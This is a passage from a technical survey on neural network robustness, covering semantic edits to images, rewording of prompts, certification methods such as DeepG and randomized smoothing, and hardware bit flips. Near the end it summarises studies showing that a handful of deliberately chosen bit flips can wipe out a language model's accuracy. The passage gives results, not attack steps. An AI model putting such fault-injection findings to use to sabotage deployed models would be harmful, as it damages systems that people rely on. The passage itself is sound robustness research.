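In the first five rows, more attributes gave the search more ways to find a failure. Most random edits in these rows were harmless, and gradient search was far better at finding the harmful ones. In the last row, however, gradient search missed many failures that ten random tries found, so a network may pass one kind of search only because that search is weak.

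Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *SemanticAdv*, attacked face verification, in which a network decides whether two photographs show the same person. They wanted the network to mistake one person for a chosen other person after an edit such as a change of hair colour. They produced in-between images in two ways. The first mixes the attribute settings before and after the edit:

x* = G(x, α·c + (1 − α)·c_new)

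Here c and c_new are the two settings and α is a single number between 0 and 1. The second way mixes the intermediate values that the generative model computes for the two settings, with a separate weight for each value.

The attack succeeded in at most 0.31% of cases with the single number α, but in nearly 100% with separate weights at the same decision threshold. In the street-scene version, the method with separate weights has 16 × 16 × 1,024 = 262,144 values to mix. A search over that many values is no longer varying a few meaningful parameters, even though the picture still seems to show only a new hair colour. These successes are therefore little evidence of how the network handles hair colour itself.

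The first method's near-zero success isn't good evidence of robustness either, because there is no reason to expect new glasses to make someone look like one particular stranger. A more relevant test would measure how often the network stops recognising people after such an edit.

At a stricter threshold, edits that affect colour or the whole face, such as changing the hair colour or making the skin paler, caused errors more often than edits to the mouth or eyebrows. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the network is more robust to changes in local shape than in colour.

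### Did the edit keep the label?

A generative model may change more than the tester intended. It may leave visible flaws, called artefacts, that could affect the classifier's output. It may also change the correct label. For example, if older faces in its training photographs are more often men, ageing a woman's face may also make it look more male. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that related attributes cannot be separated perfectly.

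Artefacts alone do not explain the results. The classifier still labelled some faces with severe artefacts correctly, and in the first five rows of the table, most random edits by the same generative models caused no errors. But the gradient search may have found settings with unusual artefacts that random edits rarely produce. The accuracy figures count the classifier as wrong whenever its answer differs from the original label, so any face whose apparent gender changed inflates the failure rate.

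In a study by Qiu and colleagues, 77 people made 2,620 judgements and picked the edited image as the reasonable-looking one in 39.1% of trials, with a margin of error of about 2 points. Images from a standard pixel attack were picked in 30.3%. The 39.1% rate is below the 50% expected from guessing by more than five times the margin, so people could often see that something was wrong, although Qiu and colleagues call the rate close to 50%.

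This rating also measures how natural an image looks, but the label in face verification is a person's identity, and a natural-looking picture may show someone else. To check that an edit preserves the label, raters would need to do the same task as the network, which here means judging whether the edited and original photographs show the same person. The failure rate should then include only images to which the raters still give the original label.

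### Rotation, viewpoint and colour in vision-language models

Vision-language models take images and text as input and answer in words. Their training sets are much larger than ImageNet, so results from 2019 and earlier may not apply to them. Some researchers have recently tested how these models handle orientation.

*RotBench* (2025) asked models how far an image had been rotated. Commercial models such as GPT-4o, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised upright images almost perfectly and upside-down ones more than 70% of the time. All the models had great difficulty telling 90-degree rotations from 270-degree ones.

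Identifying how an image is rotated is a different skill from recognising the object despite the rotation. A network whose internal values did not depend on orientation would recognise a dog equally well at every angle but could only guess the angle. The weak results on sideways images therefore don't show that these models mistake a sideways dog for something else. The results matter for a system that first works out how an image is turned and then rotates it back, because such a system would turn some sideways images upside down.

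Other tasks require the answer to change with the image, as when a 6 rotated 180 degrees becomes a 9. In *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026), two Qwen models were shown an image of a short text and had to predict how it would read after the same rotation. Across five different instructions, their accuracy was at most 2.1%. Both models scored 0% with an instruction explaining that the rotation reverses the order of the characters and turns each one upside down. The models are small, with 3 and 8 billion weights, and larger ones may do better.

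The thesis *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (2026) comes closer to testing label preservation. It examined whether Gemma-3, an open model from Google, kept describing the same person and scene when the image was rotated. Rotation caused failures, and the thesis claims that further training on rotated images fully corrected them. That claim needs to be tested on images and angles outside the training set, because the training used by Alcorn and colleagues helped little with new objects.

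*OneScene-Bench* (2026) tested models on several views of one scene. Both open and commercial models had particular trouble matching objects between views and noticing contradictions. A model could fail even if it named every object correctly in each view, so the result suggests a weakness in combining views but does not show how often a model's label for an object changes with pose.

Models can also make the opposite error with colour, giving the usual answer although the image has changed. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) tested models on images that contradict common sense, and most named an object's colour correctly only about 30% of the time. The models may be relying on the colours such objects normally have. Showing this would require asking the same questions about the same objects in their normal colours, since a model that is often wrong there too has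 a more general problem.

### Rewording a question

Text inputs can also change semantically, since the same question can be worded differently or contain typing errors. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, applied such changes to standard tests for language models. The table shows the loss of accuracy in per cent, averaged over six multiple-choice tests. Each value is for the most harmful change of its type, so chance slightly inflates the losses. Padding means extra spaces, line breaks or quotation marks around the question.

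| Model | Typing and spacing errors | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3, 32 billion weights | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Typing errors harmed every model, while paraphrases did little harm to any model except GPT-5. Romanou and colleagues suspect that paraphrases look harmless partly because another language model wrote them, in standard wording that may be easier to process. A single type of change altered the ranking of the models in 63% of cases.

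How often the meaning appears to survive depends on the test. Romanou and colleagues used a language model as judge, and three human experts for the riskiest changes, to check that the correct answer stayed the same and that no necessary information was missing. Both conditions held in 99.8% of cases. In *perturber*, Tran (2026) had a language model judge whether the two texts meant the same, and only 74% of word-level changes passed. Tran's test is stricter than necessary for a question whose answer is unchanged, but its result raises the possibility that some of the losses in the first column come from damaged questions.

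Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, argue that this kind of robustness mostly follows from being good at the task. They gave nine open models 100 questions from each of six datasets, each question in 24 versions, and counted how often a model gave the same answer to all 24. Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in this consistency. Part of the link is automatic, since a model that is always right is always consistent. But on film reviews, where accuracy was 95–97%, consistency was 81–94%, well above the 38% or so (0.96^24) expected if a model with 96% accuracy made errors independently across versions.

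The two findings are compatible because individual models can differ widely even when the average relationship is strong. On one reading test, one model was consistent on 78% of questions and another on 56%, though their accuracy differed by only one point. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues' own figures are a reason to keep measuring robustness separately, although they suggest that researchers can put less effort into it. Even on the easy film reviews, 6% to 19% of answers changed in at least one of the 24 versions.

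## Proving robustness to semantic changes

A certificate has to cover the whole range of a semantic change at once, because a grid search can miss failures between the tested values. Shifts by whole pixels are an exception, since an image has only finitely many of them and a computer can try them all. Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, did this in less than 1.4 seconds on average.

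### Why limits on pixel changes are not enough

Most verification tools try to prove that a network's answer stays the same when each input value moves by no more than a given limit. For semantic changes, this limit is usually either too small to be useful or too large to allow a proof.

With the same offset c on both readings, the example network's score at (2, 1) is 0.5 − 0.75·c, as in the previous section. As c grows from 0 to 0.6, the score falls to 0.05 but stays positive, so this calculation is a certificate for that range of offsets. It holds even though the largest offset moves the input by 0.6·√2 = 0.85, four times the distance to the nearest decision boundary (0.212).

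If each reading can rise independently by up to 0.6, the allowed inputs also include (2, 1.6), where only the second reading has risen. This input has a score of −0.7, which puts it in class B. The proof therefore fails on an input that no common offset can produce.

The problem is worse for rotation. Rotating a black shape on a white background changes some pixels from white to black. A per-pixel limit that allows this change lets every pixel take any value, so it also allows pictures of other classes.

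### Semantify-NN: the change as extra layers

Mohapatra and colleagues avoid this problem with Semantify-NN, which adds a few layers that apply the semantic change in front of the trained network. These layers store the original image as constants, so the only input is the parameter of the change, such as a shift in hue. An existing verification tool then takes a range for the parameter and computes lower and upper bounds on each neuron, layer by layer. If the lower bound on the correct class's lead over the others is positive, the tool certifies the whole range.

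In the example network, the extra layer turns c into the readings 2 + c and 1 + c. The sum entering the first hidden neuron is (2 + c) − (1 + c) = 1, whatever c is. The second hidden value is 2 + 1.5·c, which lies between 2 and 2.9. The score is at least 1.5·1 − 0.5·2.9 = 0.05, so the certificate holds.

This worked because the calculation tracked how both readings depend on c. Simple interval arithmetic ignores that dependence and gives x1 a range from 2 to 2.6 and x2 a range from 1 to 1.6, so h1 may be as low as 0.4 and the lower bound on the score is −0.85. Splitting the range of c tightens the bound because each reading varies less within a piece. With 19 equal pieces, even interval arithmetic proves that the score stays positive for every offset from 0 to 0.6.

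The colour changes in Semantify-NN fit this scheme well because ReLUs can express them exactly. For example, ReLU(v) − ReLU(v − 1) limits v to between 0 and 1. Brightness and contrast changes turn a pixel value x into (1 + e_c)·x + e_b, where e_c is the contrast change and e_b the brightness change, and then limit the result to the same range.

The next table gives the average certified range for two small networks, a convolutional network for CIFAR10 photographs and a fully connected one with four layers of 256 neurons for German traffic signs. The last column gives the average size of the smallest harmful change that a grid search found, so the largest range that any method could certify lies between the values in the last two columns. Saturation and lightness run from 0 to 1.

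| Change and network | Limits on each pixel | Extra layers | Extra layers and splitting | Harmful change found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue, CIFAR10 | 2.8° | 24° | 108° | 118° |
| Hue, traffic signs | 5.5° | 46° | 139° | 143° |
| Saturation, CIFAR10 | 0.019 | 0.169 | 0.389 | 0.404 |
| Saturation, traffic signs | 0.020 | 0.380 | 0.435 | 0.444 |
| Lightness, CIFAR10 | 0.002 | 0.080 | 0.273 | 0.303 |
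| Lightness, traffic signs | 0.005 | 0.134 | 0.332 | 0.365 |
| Rotation, CIFAR10 | – | 0.008° | 10.7° | 30.8° |
| Rotation, traffic signs | – | 0.04° | 31.5° | 33.4° |

For colour changes, the certified ranges are close to the smallest changes found to cause misclassification, so better verification could extend them only slightly. However, Mohapatra and colleagues tested each image against only one randomly chosen wrong class, and ranges that rule out every wrong class may be shorter.

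A wide certified range is also not always desirable. For a network that reads traffic lights, a range of 139° would include the shift from red to green.

To certify robustness to brightness and contrast changes together, Mohapatra and colleagues capped the contrast change at 0.01, 0.03 or 0.05 and certified the largest brightness change they could. Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020) report in *TSS* that Semantify-NN certified at most 74% of MNIST handwritten digits when contrast could vary by 5% and brightness by 50%.

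### Why rotation is harder

Without splitting, Semantify-NN certified rotations of only 0.008° on CIFAR10. Rotations are hard to certify because of interpolation. After a rotation, each new pixel corresponds to a position between four original pixels, and its value is a weighted average of theirs. In the usual bilinear interpolation, each weight is the product of a horizontal and a vertical factor that both depend on the position.

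Suppose three of the four pixels are black (0) and the fourth is white (1), and the position moves diagonally towards the white pixel from the black pixel opposite it. When it has gone a fraction t of the way, both factors for the white pixel equal t, so the new value is t². The pixel value therefore follows a curve even though the position moves in a straight line. In a real rotation, the position also depends on the sine and cosine of the angle, and the curve changes shape each time the position crosses into another group of four pixels.

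Verification tools of this type enclose such curves between straight lines, which leaves a large gap when the range is wide. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that if one pass of such a tool certifies two images, it also certifies every mixture of them. They show two pictures of a 3 whose average looks like an 8. If a network classifies all three pictures correctly, the tool can't certify both 3s in one pass, so it has to split the range of angles.

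Splitting alone would have needed about 40,000 pieces. Mohapatra and colleagues therefore used intervals of 0.5° and divided each into 100 smaller parts. They computed every neuron's range separately for each part, but merged these ranges before drawing the straight lines, so the slow part of the calculation ran only once per interval.

### DeepG: lines from samples, then a correction

Balunović and colleagues introduced DeepG in 2019. It finds tighter lines by treating the rotation and the interpolation as one function of the angle. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) describes its three steps. The pixel value t² can illustrate them.

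First, DeepG computes the pixel value at a few sampled values of t and finds the line that lies at or below all the samples with the smallest average gap. With samples at t = 0, 0.5 and 1, the pixel values are 0, 0.25 and 1, and 0.5·t is one of the best lines. It isn't a valid lower bound yet, because at t = 0.25 the line is at 0.125 but the pixel value is 0.0625.

The second step bounds how fast the gap between pixel and line can change. Here the gap is t² − 0.5·t, and its slope is never steeper than 1.5, a bound called a Lipschitz constant.

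In the third step, DeepG splits the range into pieces, computes the gap at the middle of each piece and subtracts the most the gap could fall between there and the edge of the piece. With 100 pieces, no point is more than 0.005 from a midpoint, so the gap can fall at most 1.5 × 0.005 = 0.0075 below the nearest computed value. The lowest computed value is −0.0625, so moving the line down by 0.070 makes it valid everywhere. DeepG repeats this for an upper line and for every pixel, then passes the lines to a verification tool.

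Cohen and colleagues ran DeepG on 100 test images per dataset. For rotations of up to 30° in either direction, it certified 98% of MNIST digits but took 211 seconds per image. On CIFAR10, it certified 65% of images for rotations of up to 10°, compared with the network's clean accuracy of 74%, and took about 40 minutes per image on an older processor.

Their version, Super-DeepG, replaces the step-by-step searches with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate for all pixels at once. It certified the same shares in 0.4 seconds for MNIST and 7.6 seconds for CIFAR10. This speed also made it feasible to certify larger images. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, Super-DeepG certified 18% of the images for rotations of up to 5°, with a network not specially trained for rotation.

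*Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) replaces each straight line with several connected segments, which fit the curved pixel values better but make verification harder. With the MNIST range cut into 6° intervals, this method certified 91% of the digits and Super-DeepG certified 86%. With 1° intervals, Super-DeepG certified 98% and was still much faster than the published time for the segment method. Many simple proofs over short intervals therefore worked better here than a few elaborate ones over long intervals.

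### Certificates from random votes

The methods so far examine a network's weights, which becomes too expensive for large networks. TSS, short for transformation-specific smoothing, needs only the network's answers. It applies many random versions of a change to an image, runs the network on each and returns the most common answer:

g(x) = the class y with the highest P_ε [ f(T(x; ε)) = y ]

Here T is the change and ε is its random strength, for example a brightness offset drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The certificate applies to this voting classifier g, not to the original network f.

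Suppose class A gets a share p_A of the votes and the next class gets p_B. If the image is already brighter by a, the random offsets are centred on a instead of 0. The two distributions overlap, so the vote cannot change arbitrarily. In the worst case, the share of A falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − a/σ) and the share of the other class rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + a/σ), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ. These two shares are equal when a reaches

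R = (σ/2)·( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

and below this radius the answer cannot change. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.95 and p_B = 0.05, the radius is 0.25 × (1.645 + 1.645) = 0.82.

The vote shares must be estimated from a limited number of votes. In the example network at (2, 1), the class is A for every common offset below 0.667. With σ = 0.5, A's true share of the votes is therefore 90.9%, and the formula gives a radius of 0.667, which equals the true limit. But if a tester counts 9,090 votes for A out of 10,000, the true share could be slightly lower. A lower bound that holds with 99.9% confidence is about 90%, which reduces the radius to 0.64. Li and colleagues also use a 0.1% error level, with up to 10,000 votes for each sampled rotation angle and 100,000 for simpler changes.

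The argument relies on two successive changes being equivalent to a single change of the same kind. This is true of brightness offsets but only approximately true of rotations, because interpolation blurs the image each time. Rotating an image by 15° twice gives a slightly different result from rotating it by 30° once.

For rotation, Li and colleagues therefore add random noise to the pixels instead of varying the angle. They rotate the image to many sampled angles and compute the radius R for each from the votes on its noisy copies. They then bound the distance from every other rotated image in the range to the nearest sampled one. If this distance is always below the smallest radius, the whole range is certified. The sampled angles need to be close together because R is small. On a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a radius of 0.82 is an average change of about half a brightness level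 out of 255.

The following results are percentages for ImageNet, where the ordinary network's clean accuracy is 74.4%. "Under search" means accuracy against the strongest attack that Li and colleagues tried.

| Change | Voting, clean | Voting, certified | Voting, under search | Ordinary, under search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness ±40% | 72.2 | 70.0 | 70.4 | 18.4 |
| Gaussian blur | 59.2 | 51.6 | 52.6 | 8.2 |
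| Shift of up to 100 pixels | 72.6 | 50.0 | 69.2 | 46.2 |
| Rotation ±30° | 46.2 | 30.4 | 37.8 | 37.0 |
| Size ±30% | 50.8 | 26.4 | 36.4 | 49.8 |

For brightness and blur, the voting classifier is clearly better than the ordinary network, even in its guaranteed accuracy. Li and colleagues trained the underlying networks on randomly changed images, which accounts for part of this gain.

For rotation, the table doesn't show which classifier is more robust, because the voting classifier's worst-case accuracy lies between 30.4% and 37.8%, while the ordinary network's could be anywhere up to 37.0%. A user who chooses the voting classifier gives up 28 points of clean accuracy mainly to know its lower limit. Doubling the noise level σ from 0.5 to 1 lowered the certified accuracy for rotation from 30.4% to 20.0%, because the network could no longer recognise many of the noisy images.

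Certification took roughly 200 to 2,000 seconds per ImageNet image. On CIFAR10, Li and colleagues report 63.6% certified accuracy for rotations of up to 30°, compared with 10.6% for DeepG. However, they stopped DeepG after 1,000 seconds per image. In tests by Cohen and colleagues, DeepG needed more than twice as long for a third of the range, so the comparison probably understates what it can do.

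### Camera motion, weather and faces

Rotating a flat picture cannot reproduce the change in perspective when a camera turns or moves. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) extends the DeepG approach to such motion. The method assumes a flat scene, such as a road sign or a runway, an unobstructed view and no unknown lens distortion. Under these assumptions, each pixel has an exact formula in terms of the camera's position and angle.

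The share of MNIST digits certified as robust to the camera turning sideways was 76% for turns of up to 1°, 25% at 5° and 0% at 10°. On CIFAR10, the share was 7% at 5°. For the traffic-sign networks from a verification competition, no images were certified for any of six kinds of motion. A classifier that decides whether a runway is visible was certified for 16% of images when the camera moved by up to 10 cm, and for 1% when it turned by up to 1°.

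Some of these results, which Durand and colleagues describe as weaknesses of the networks, may instead be weaknesses of the proofs. The bounds enclose more images than the camera can produce, so a failed proof doesn't show that any real view changes the answer. In addition, 178 of the traffic-sign tests ran out of time. The steep drop with angle also resembles the effect of long intervals in the tests by Cohen and colleagues. Proving five ranges of 1° separately might certify many more digits at 5° than one proof over the whole range. Searching for actual failures in the same ranges would help distinguish weak networks from weak proofs.

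Scenes with depth are harder still. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) includes a test called MetaRoom, which uses detailed 3D scans of indoor scenes. The camera moves by, for example, 0.01 mm or turns by 0.00025°, far less than a moving robot vibrates. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) keeps the test, with convolutional networks of four and six layers that sort 32-by-56-pixel images into 20 classes. Each pixel has its own lower and upper limit, so the test also allows combinations of pixel values that no camera position can produce, as with the input (2, 1.6) above.

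Changes in weather and facial features have no simple formula. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes two ways to define them. GCERT and ApproxLine certify over the internal settings of a generative model, for example along the path from a face without glasses to the same face with glasses. The paper's own method uses text prompts to define the change for models that handle both images and text. In both cases, the proof covers a learned approximation rather than the real change. A certificate over generated fog covers every image along the generator's path, but real fog may look different from all of them.

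### What a certificate covers

Even a certificate for a simple change such as rotation by up to 30° depends on how the software implements it. Mohapatra and colleagues fill the empty corners of a rotated image by extending its edges, while Li and colleagues black out everything outside the largest circle that fits in the picture. For sideways camera turns of up to 2.5° on CIFAR10, Durand and colleagues certified 34% of the images when the empty areas were filled with black and 42% when they were filled with mirrored content. A real camera that turns by 10° records the scene again, with new noise, rather than interpolating a stored picture.

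The brightness certificates of Li and colleagues do not account for saturation. Their formula lets pixel values exceed the maximum, so an overexposed photograph may lie outside the certified set even if the brightness change is within 40%.

A certificate also covers the stated change only when nothing else changes. An offset of 0.6 is within the example network's certified range, but it leaves a margin of only 0.05, so a further sensor error of 0.021 in the worst direction changes the answer. Separate certificates for brightness and rotation don't cover a picture that is both brighter and rotated. Li and colleagues certified such combinations directly. For rotation of up to 30° with brightness changes of up to 20%, certified accuracy on ImageNet was 26.8%, compared with 30.4% for rotation alone.

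Each certificate applies to only one starting image. The published percentages are averages over test images, often only 100, which gives a figure such as 65% a standard error of about 5 percentage points. These averages estimate how often certification would succeed on similar images, but they don't guarantee anything about a particular new image. A car or aircraft would have to certify each new image as it arrives, and even 0.4 seconds per image is too slow for video. If the new image has no known label, the certificate shows only that the network's answer stays the same, and that answer could still be wrong.

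Certificates based on random votes have a small chance of being wrong. If that chance is at most 0.1% per image, one would expect at most 0.5 false certificates among 500 test images. Cohen and colleagues, who work on runway detection for aircraft, exclude the method because they require a proof without this uncertainty.

The proofs based on bounds avoid sampling error but assume that the network's arithmetic matches the arithmetic in the proof. At an offset of 0.6, the example network's score is 1.5·1 − 0.5·2.9 = 0.05. If a chip that stores numbers less precisely rounds the weight 1.5 to 1.44, the score becomes −0.01 and the class changes to B. A certificate for the original weights therefore doesn't automatically apply to a compressed version of the network, and it doesn't cover a memory error that changes a weight during use.

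## Bit flips and failed components in digital hardware

A digital chip stores each weight and intermediate value of a network as a row of bits, each 0 or 1. A hardware fault can change these bits or the results of calculations that use them.

### Causes and outcomes

A high-energy particle can leave a trail of electric charge in silicon. A bit flips when this charge exceeds a critical threshold, as Ma and Bloom (2026) explain in *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals*. The memory cell still works afterwards, so the fault is transient, but the wrong bit stays in memory until the chip rewrites it. One particle can also flip several neighbouring cells.

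A dip in the supply voltage makes transistors switch more slowly. If a result isn't ready when the clock ticks, the chip stores a wrong value. Heat can cause the same timing error. Over the years, heat and current also wear out transistors and wires. These worn parts may fail now and then at first and later leave a bit stuck at 0 or 1. Rewriting the memory repairs a flipped bit but not a stuck one. A bit stuck at 0 does no harm as long as the correct value is also 0.

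A fault can have three outcomes. The network may mask it, for example when the correct and corrupted sums are both negative, so a ReLU outputs zero either way. The chip may crash or stop responding, which is easy to notice. Or the chip may return a wrong result without warning, which is called silent data corruption.

### Why the position of the bit matters

Many networks use 32-bit floating-point numbers. One bit holds the sign, eight hold an exponent and 23 hold a fraction:

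value = ± (1 + fraction) · 2^(exponent − 127)

The example network's weight of −0.5 equals −1 · 2^(−1), so its exponent field holds 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping the highest exponent bit turns 126 into 254 and the weight into −2^127, about −1.7 × 10^38. The next table shows the effects of this flip and five others at the input (2, 1), where the undamaged network's score is 0.5.

| Flipped bit of −0.5 | New weight | Score | Class |
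|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 0.5 | 2.5 | A |
| Highest exponent bit | −1.7 × 10^38 | minus infinity | B |
| Second-highest exponent bit | −2.7 × 10^−20 | 1.5 | A |
| Lowest exponent bit | −1.0 | −0.5 | B |
| Highest fraction bit | −0.75 | 0 | B |
| Lowest fraction bit | −0.50000006 | 0.4999999 | A |

Only three of the 32 possible bit flips, those marked B, change the answer at this input. Two of the three produce ordinary weights, −1.0 and −0.75.

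Chips for small devices often store weights as 8-bit whole numbers instead, a method called quantisation. With a step of 0.0125, the weight 1.5 becomes 120, or 01111000. The top bit counts as −128, so flipping it gives −8, which represents a weight of −0.1. The score falls to −1.1 and the class changes to B. Flipping the lowest bit gives a weight of 1.5125 and a score of 0.5125, close to the original. No single flip can change a weight by more than 128 × 0.0125 = 1.6, so quantisation rules out errors as large as 10^38.

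Flipping a lower bit can do more harm than flipping a higher one. The weight −0.5 is stored as −40 in this format. Flipping its sign bit changes the weight to 1.1, which raises the score to 3.7 and leaves the class at A. If the next bit down flips instead, the weight becomes −1.3, which lowers the score to −1.1 and changes the class. Ma and Bloom cite PrioriFI, earlier work on small quantised networks in which the more significant bit was often not the more harmful one.

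### Do networks degrade gracefully?

A permanent fault can disable a whole neuron, so that it always sends 0. At (2, 1), the example network keeps its answer when h2 is dead, as the first section showed, but a dead h1 lowers the score to −1.0 and changes the answer. A dead h2 does change the answer for some other inputs. For positive readings, the intact network chooses A when x1 is more than 1.6 times x2, while the network without h2 chooses A whenever x1 is larger than x2, and the network without h1 never chooses A. If both readings are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and the same maximum, a dead h2 changes 19% of the answers and a dead h1 changes 31%.

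The first section described the bound that El Mhamdi and colleagues give for dead neurons in a network with one hidden layer. Their general bound covers deeper networks. If f neurons die in one layer, the output error is at most

f · C · w_out · (K · N · w) · (K · N · w) · …

with one factor in brackets for each later hidden layer. Here C is the largest output of a neuron in the damaged layer, w_out is the largest weight leading to the network's output and K is the steepest slope of the activation function, which is 1 for a ReLU. N is the number of neurons in the later layer, and w is the largest weight leading into it. With 100 neurons per layer and a largest weight of 0.1, each later layer multiplies the bound by 10. Real errors grow more slowly, because most weights are smaller than the largest one and errors of opposite sign partly cancel.

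Using the average weights instead of the largest ones gives a bound on the average error. For one dead neuron in the example network at (2, 1), that bound is 1 × 2 × 1.0 = 2.0, and the actual average is 1.25. El Mhamdi and colleagues also tested small networks trained on handwritten digits. The measured errors stayed below the bound, and networks trained with dropout had smaller errors. Trying every combination of up to five dead neurons out of 48 took about two months of computing, whereas the bound can be calculated from the weights alone.

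These results support the old belief that networks degrade gracefully, but only if neurons fail independently, their normal outputs have a known maximum, the network has more neurons than it needs, and a failed neuron outputs 0. A bit flip can violate the last assumption because it can make a neuron output an enormous value. In the example network, the worst-case bound for one dead neuron is 3.0, while flipping the top exponent bit changes the score by more than 10^38.

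*Terminal Brain Damage* (Hong, Frigo et al., 2019) simulated single bit flips in 19 image classifiers with 32-bit weights. It counted a parameter as vulnerable if flipping just one of its bits could cut the classifier's accuracy by more than a tenth of its original value. In 18 of the classifiers, between 41% and 51% of the parameters were vulnerable. Most classifiers had at least one bit whose flip removed over 90% of their accuracy.

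Nearly all the damage came from flips in the highest exponent bit. In the five networks where Hong and colleagues compared flip directions, only flips from 0 to 1 did serious harm. The activation function also mattered, because a ReLU replaces a huge negative sum with zero, which makes many flips in negative weights harmless. The nineteenth classifier used a different activation function that let negative values through, and 99% of its parameters were vulnerable.

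Doubling the width of every layer left the vulnerable share at about 50%, and dropout lowered it by at most 6.3 percentage points. Spare neurons and dropout can compensate for a neuron that outputs nothing, but not for one whose output is larger than all the others combined.

A random flip is still unlikely to hit the worst bit. In VGG16, a large classifier, flipping the highest exponent bit does serious damage for about 42% of parameters. Each parameter has 32 bits, so a random flip does serious damage in at least 1.3% of cases. After about 52 independent random flips, the chance of at least one harmful flip reaches 50%. Hong and colleagues mention a much more reassuring earlier result, in which random errors in 2,600 of 2.5 million parameters reduced a classifier's accuracy by no more than 5%. At 1.3% per flip, 2,600 flips would include about 34 harmful ones, so that result probably depends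 on a different number format or a milder kind of error.

### Quantised networks and language models

Hong and colleagues reduced the share of vulnerable parameters in their digit classifiers from 50% to between 1% and 2% by storing weights in fewer bits. Quantised networks are still vulnerable to some bit flips. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) tested OPT-125M, a small language model, with its weights stored in 8 bits. Each of 500 trials flipped three random bits in every 10,000, which damages about one weight in 400. Perplexity, which is low when a model predicts text well, stayed near its normal value in most trials, but it exceeded 100 in 26 of them and reached 6,442 in the worst. About one damaged copy in 20 was therefore useless, which an average over all trials would not show.

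A few bit flips chosen to do the most damage can reduce a network's accuracy to almost zero. *BitFlipScope* (2025) cites a case in which three flips took an 8-bit version of the language model LLaMA3 8B from 67.3% accuracy to 0%, and another in which 13 flips took the image classifier ResNet-18 from 69.8% to 0.1%. *SBFA* (2025) reports near-zero accuracy after a single flip in both 8-bit and 16-bit language models, including large ones. A limited change in a weight can have this effect because the chip multiplies the change by the incoming value, which may be large. These figures show the possible damage from a flip rather than the likely damage, because radiation flips bits at random.

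It is less clear whether larger models tolerate flips better. *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* (2025) simulated attacks on models with 1.5 to 70 billion weights. After 5,000 flips, the smallest model had an accuracy of 4.8% and the largest 58.4%. But 5,000 flips is one for every 300,000 weights in the small model and one for every 14 million in the large one. Radiation strikes memory in proportion to its size, so in the same environment the large model would have about 47 times as many flips. A fair test for radiation would compare the models at the same number of flips per bit.

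In the same experiments, a model with 7 billion weights had 40.7% accuracy after 500 bit flips and 15.3% after 5,000. The paper describes a gradual loss of accuracy followed by a collapse.

*Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) studied single random bit flips in three language models with 3.8 to 8.5 billion weights, stored as 16-bit floating-point numbers. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with one pass through the network for each. The table gives the three models' average accuracy, in per cent, when the flip occurs during the pass that produces the first token.

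| Test | No fault | Flip in an intermediate value | Flip in a weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 83.7 | 79.5 | 83.1 |
| ARC (multiple-choice science questions) | 76.3 | 73.4 | 75.8 |
| GSM8K (maths problems) | 61.2 | 60.0 | 59.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 42.4 | 38.5 | 37.4 |

In the first two tests, the first token decides the answer, and flips in intermediate values do the most harm. The other two tests require long answers, so a flipped weight does more harm because it affects every later token, while an error in an intermediate value may disappear if the current token comes out right.

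The losses look small because they are averages over many harmless flips and a few disastrous ones. The loss of 4.2 points on BoolQ would result if one flip in 20 turned a correct answer into a wrong one and the rest did nothing. Each of the 16 bit positions receives one flip in 16, so a single very sensitive position could account for most of the loss. Huang and colleagues find that certain exponent bits cause most of the damage.

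Huang and colleagues also found that errors in the last three or four of about 30 blocks of layers were the most harmful, since few layers remain to dampen them. Within the last block, the most sensitive step was compressing a long list of values into a shorter one. They conclude that compression amplifies errors and expansion dilutes them. However, the compressing step is also the last in its block, so its closeness to the output could explain part of the effect.

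The results for questions in other languages show that faults can be hard to detect in a model that already performs poorly. Some models were close to guessing on these questions, and a bit flip can hardly lower accuracy that is already near chance.

### Simulations, pulses and particle beams

All these experiments introduced faults by changing numbers in software. Engineers can also simulate the circuits of a chip, disturb a real chip with an electromagnetic pulse, or expose it to a particle beam. These methods differ in cost and in what engineers can learn from them.

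| Method | Realism | Cost | What the tester can observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Leaves out the chip's control circuits | Low, and no chip needed | Every weight and intermediate value |
| Circuit simulation | Follows one chip design step by step | Slow, and requires the design files | Every register in every clock cycle |
| Electromagnetic pulse | Real chip, but a substitute for radiation | Laboratory equipment, far cheaper than a beam | Mostly the chip's outputs |
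| Particle beam | Closest to radiation in use | Special facility with limited time | Outputs and any memory the chip can read back |

*Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues, 2025) simulated the circuits of an accelerator, a chip designed to run neural networks. The chip stores weights and intermediate values in 8 bits but adds their products in 32-bit registers called accumulators. In a fully connected digit classifier, a bit flip in an accumulator changed the predicted class in up to 25% of cases, while flips in the 8-bit registers rarely had an effect.

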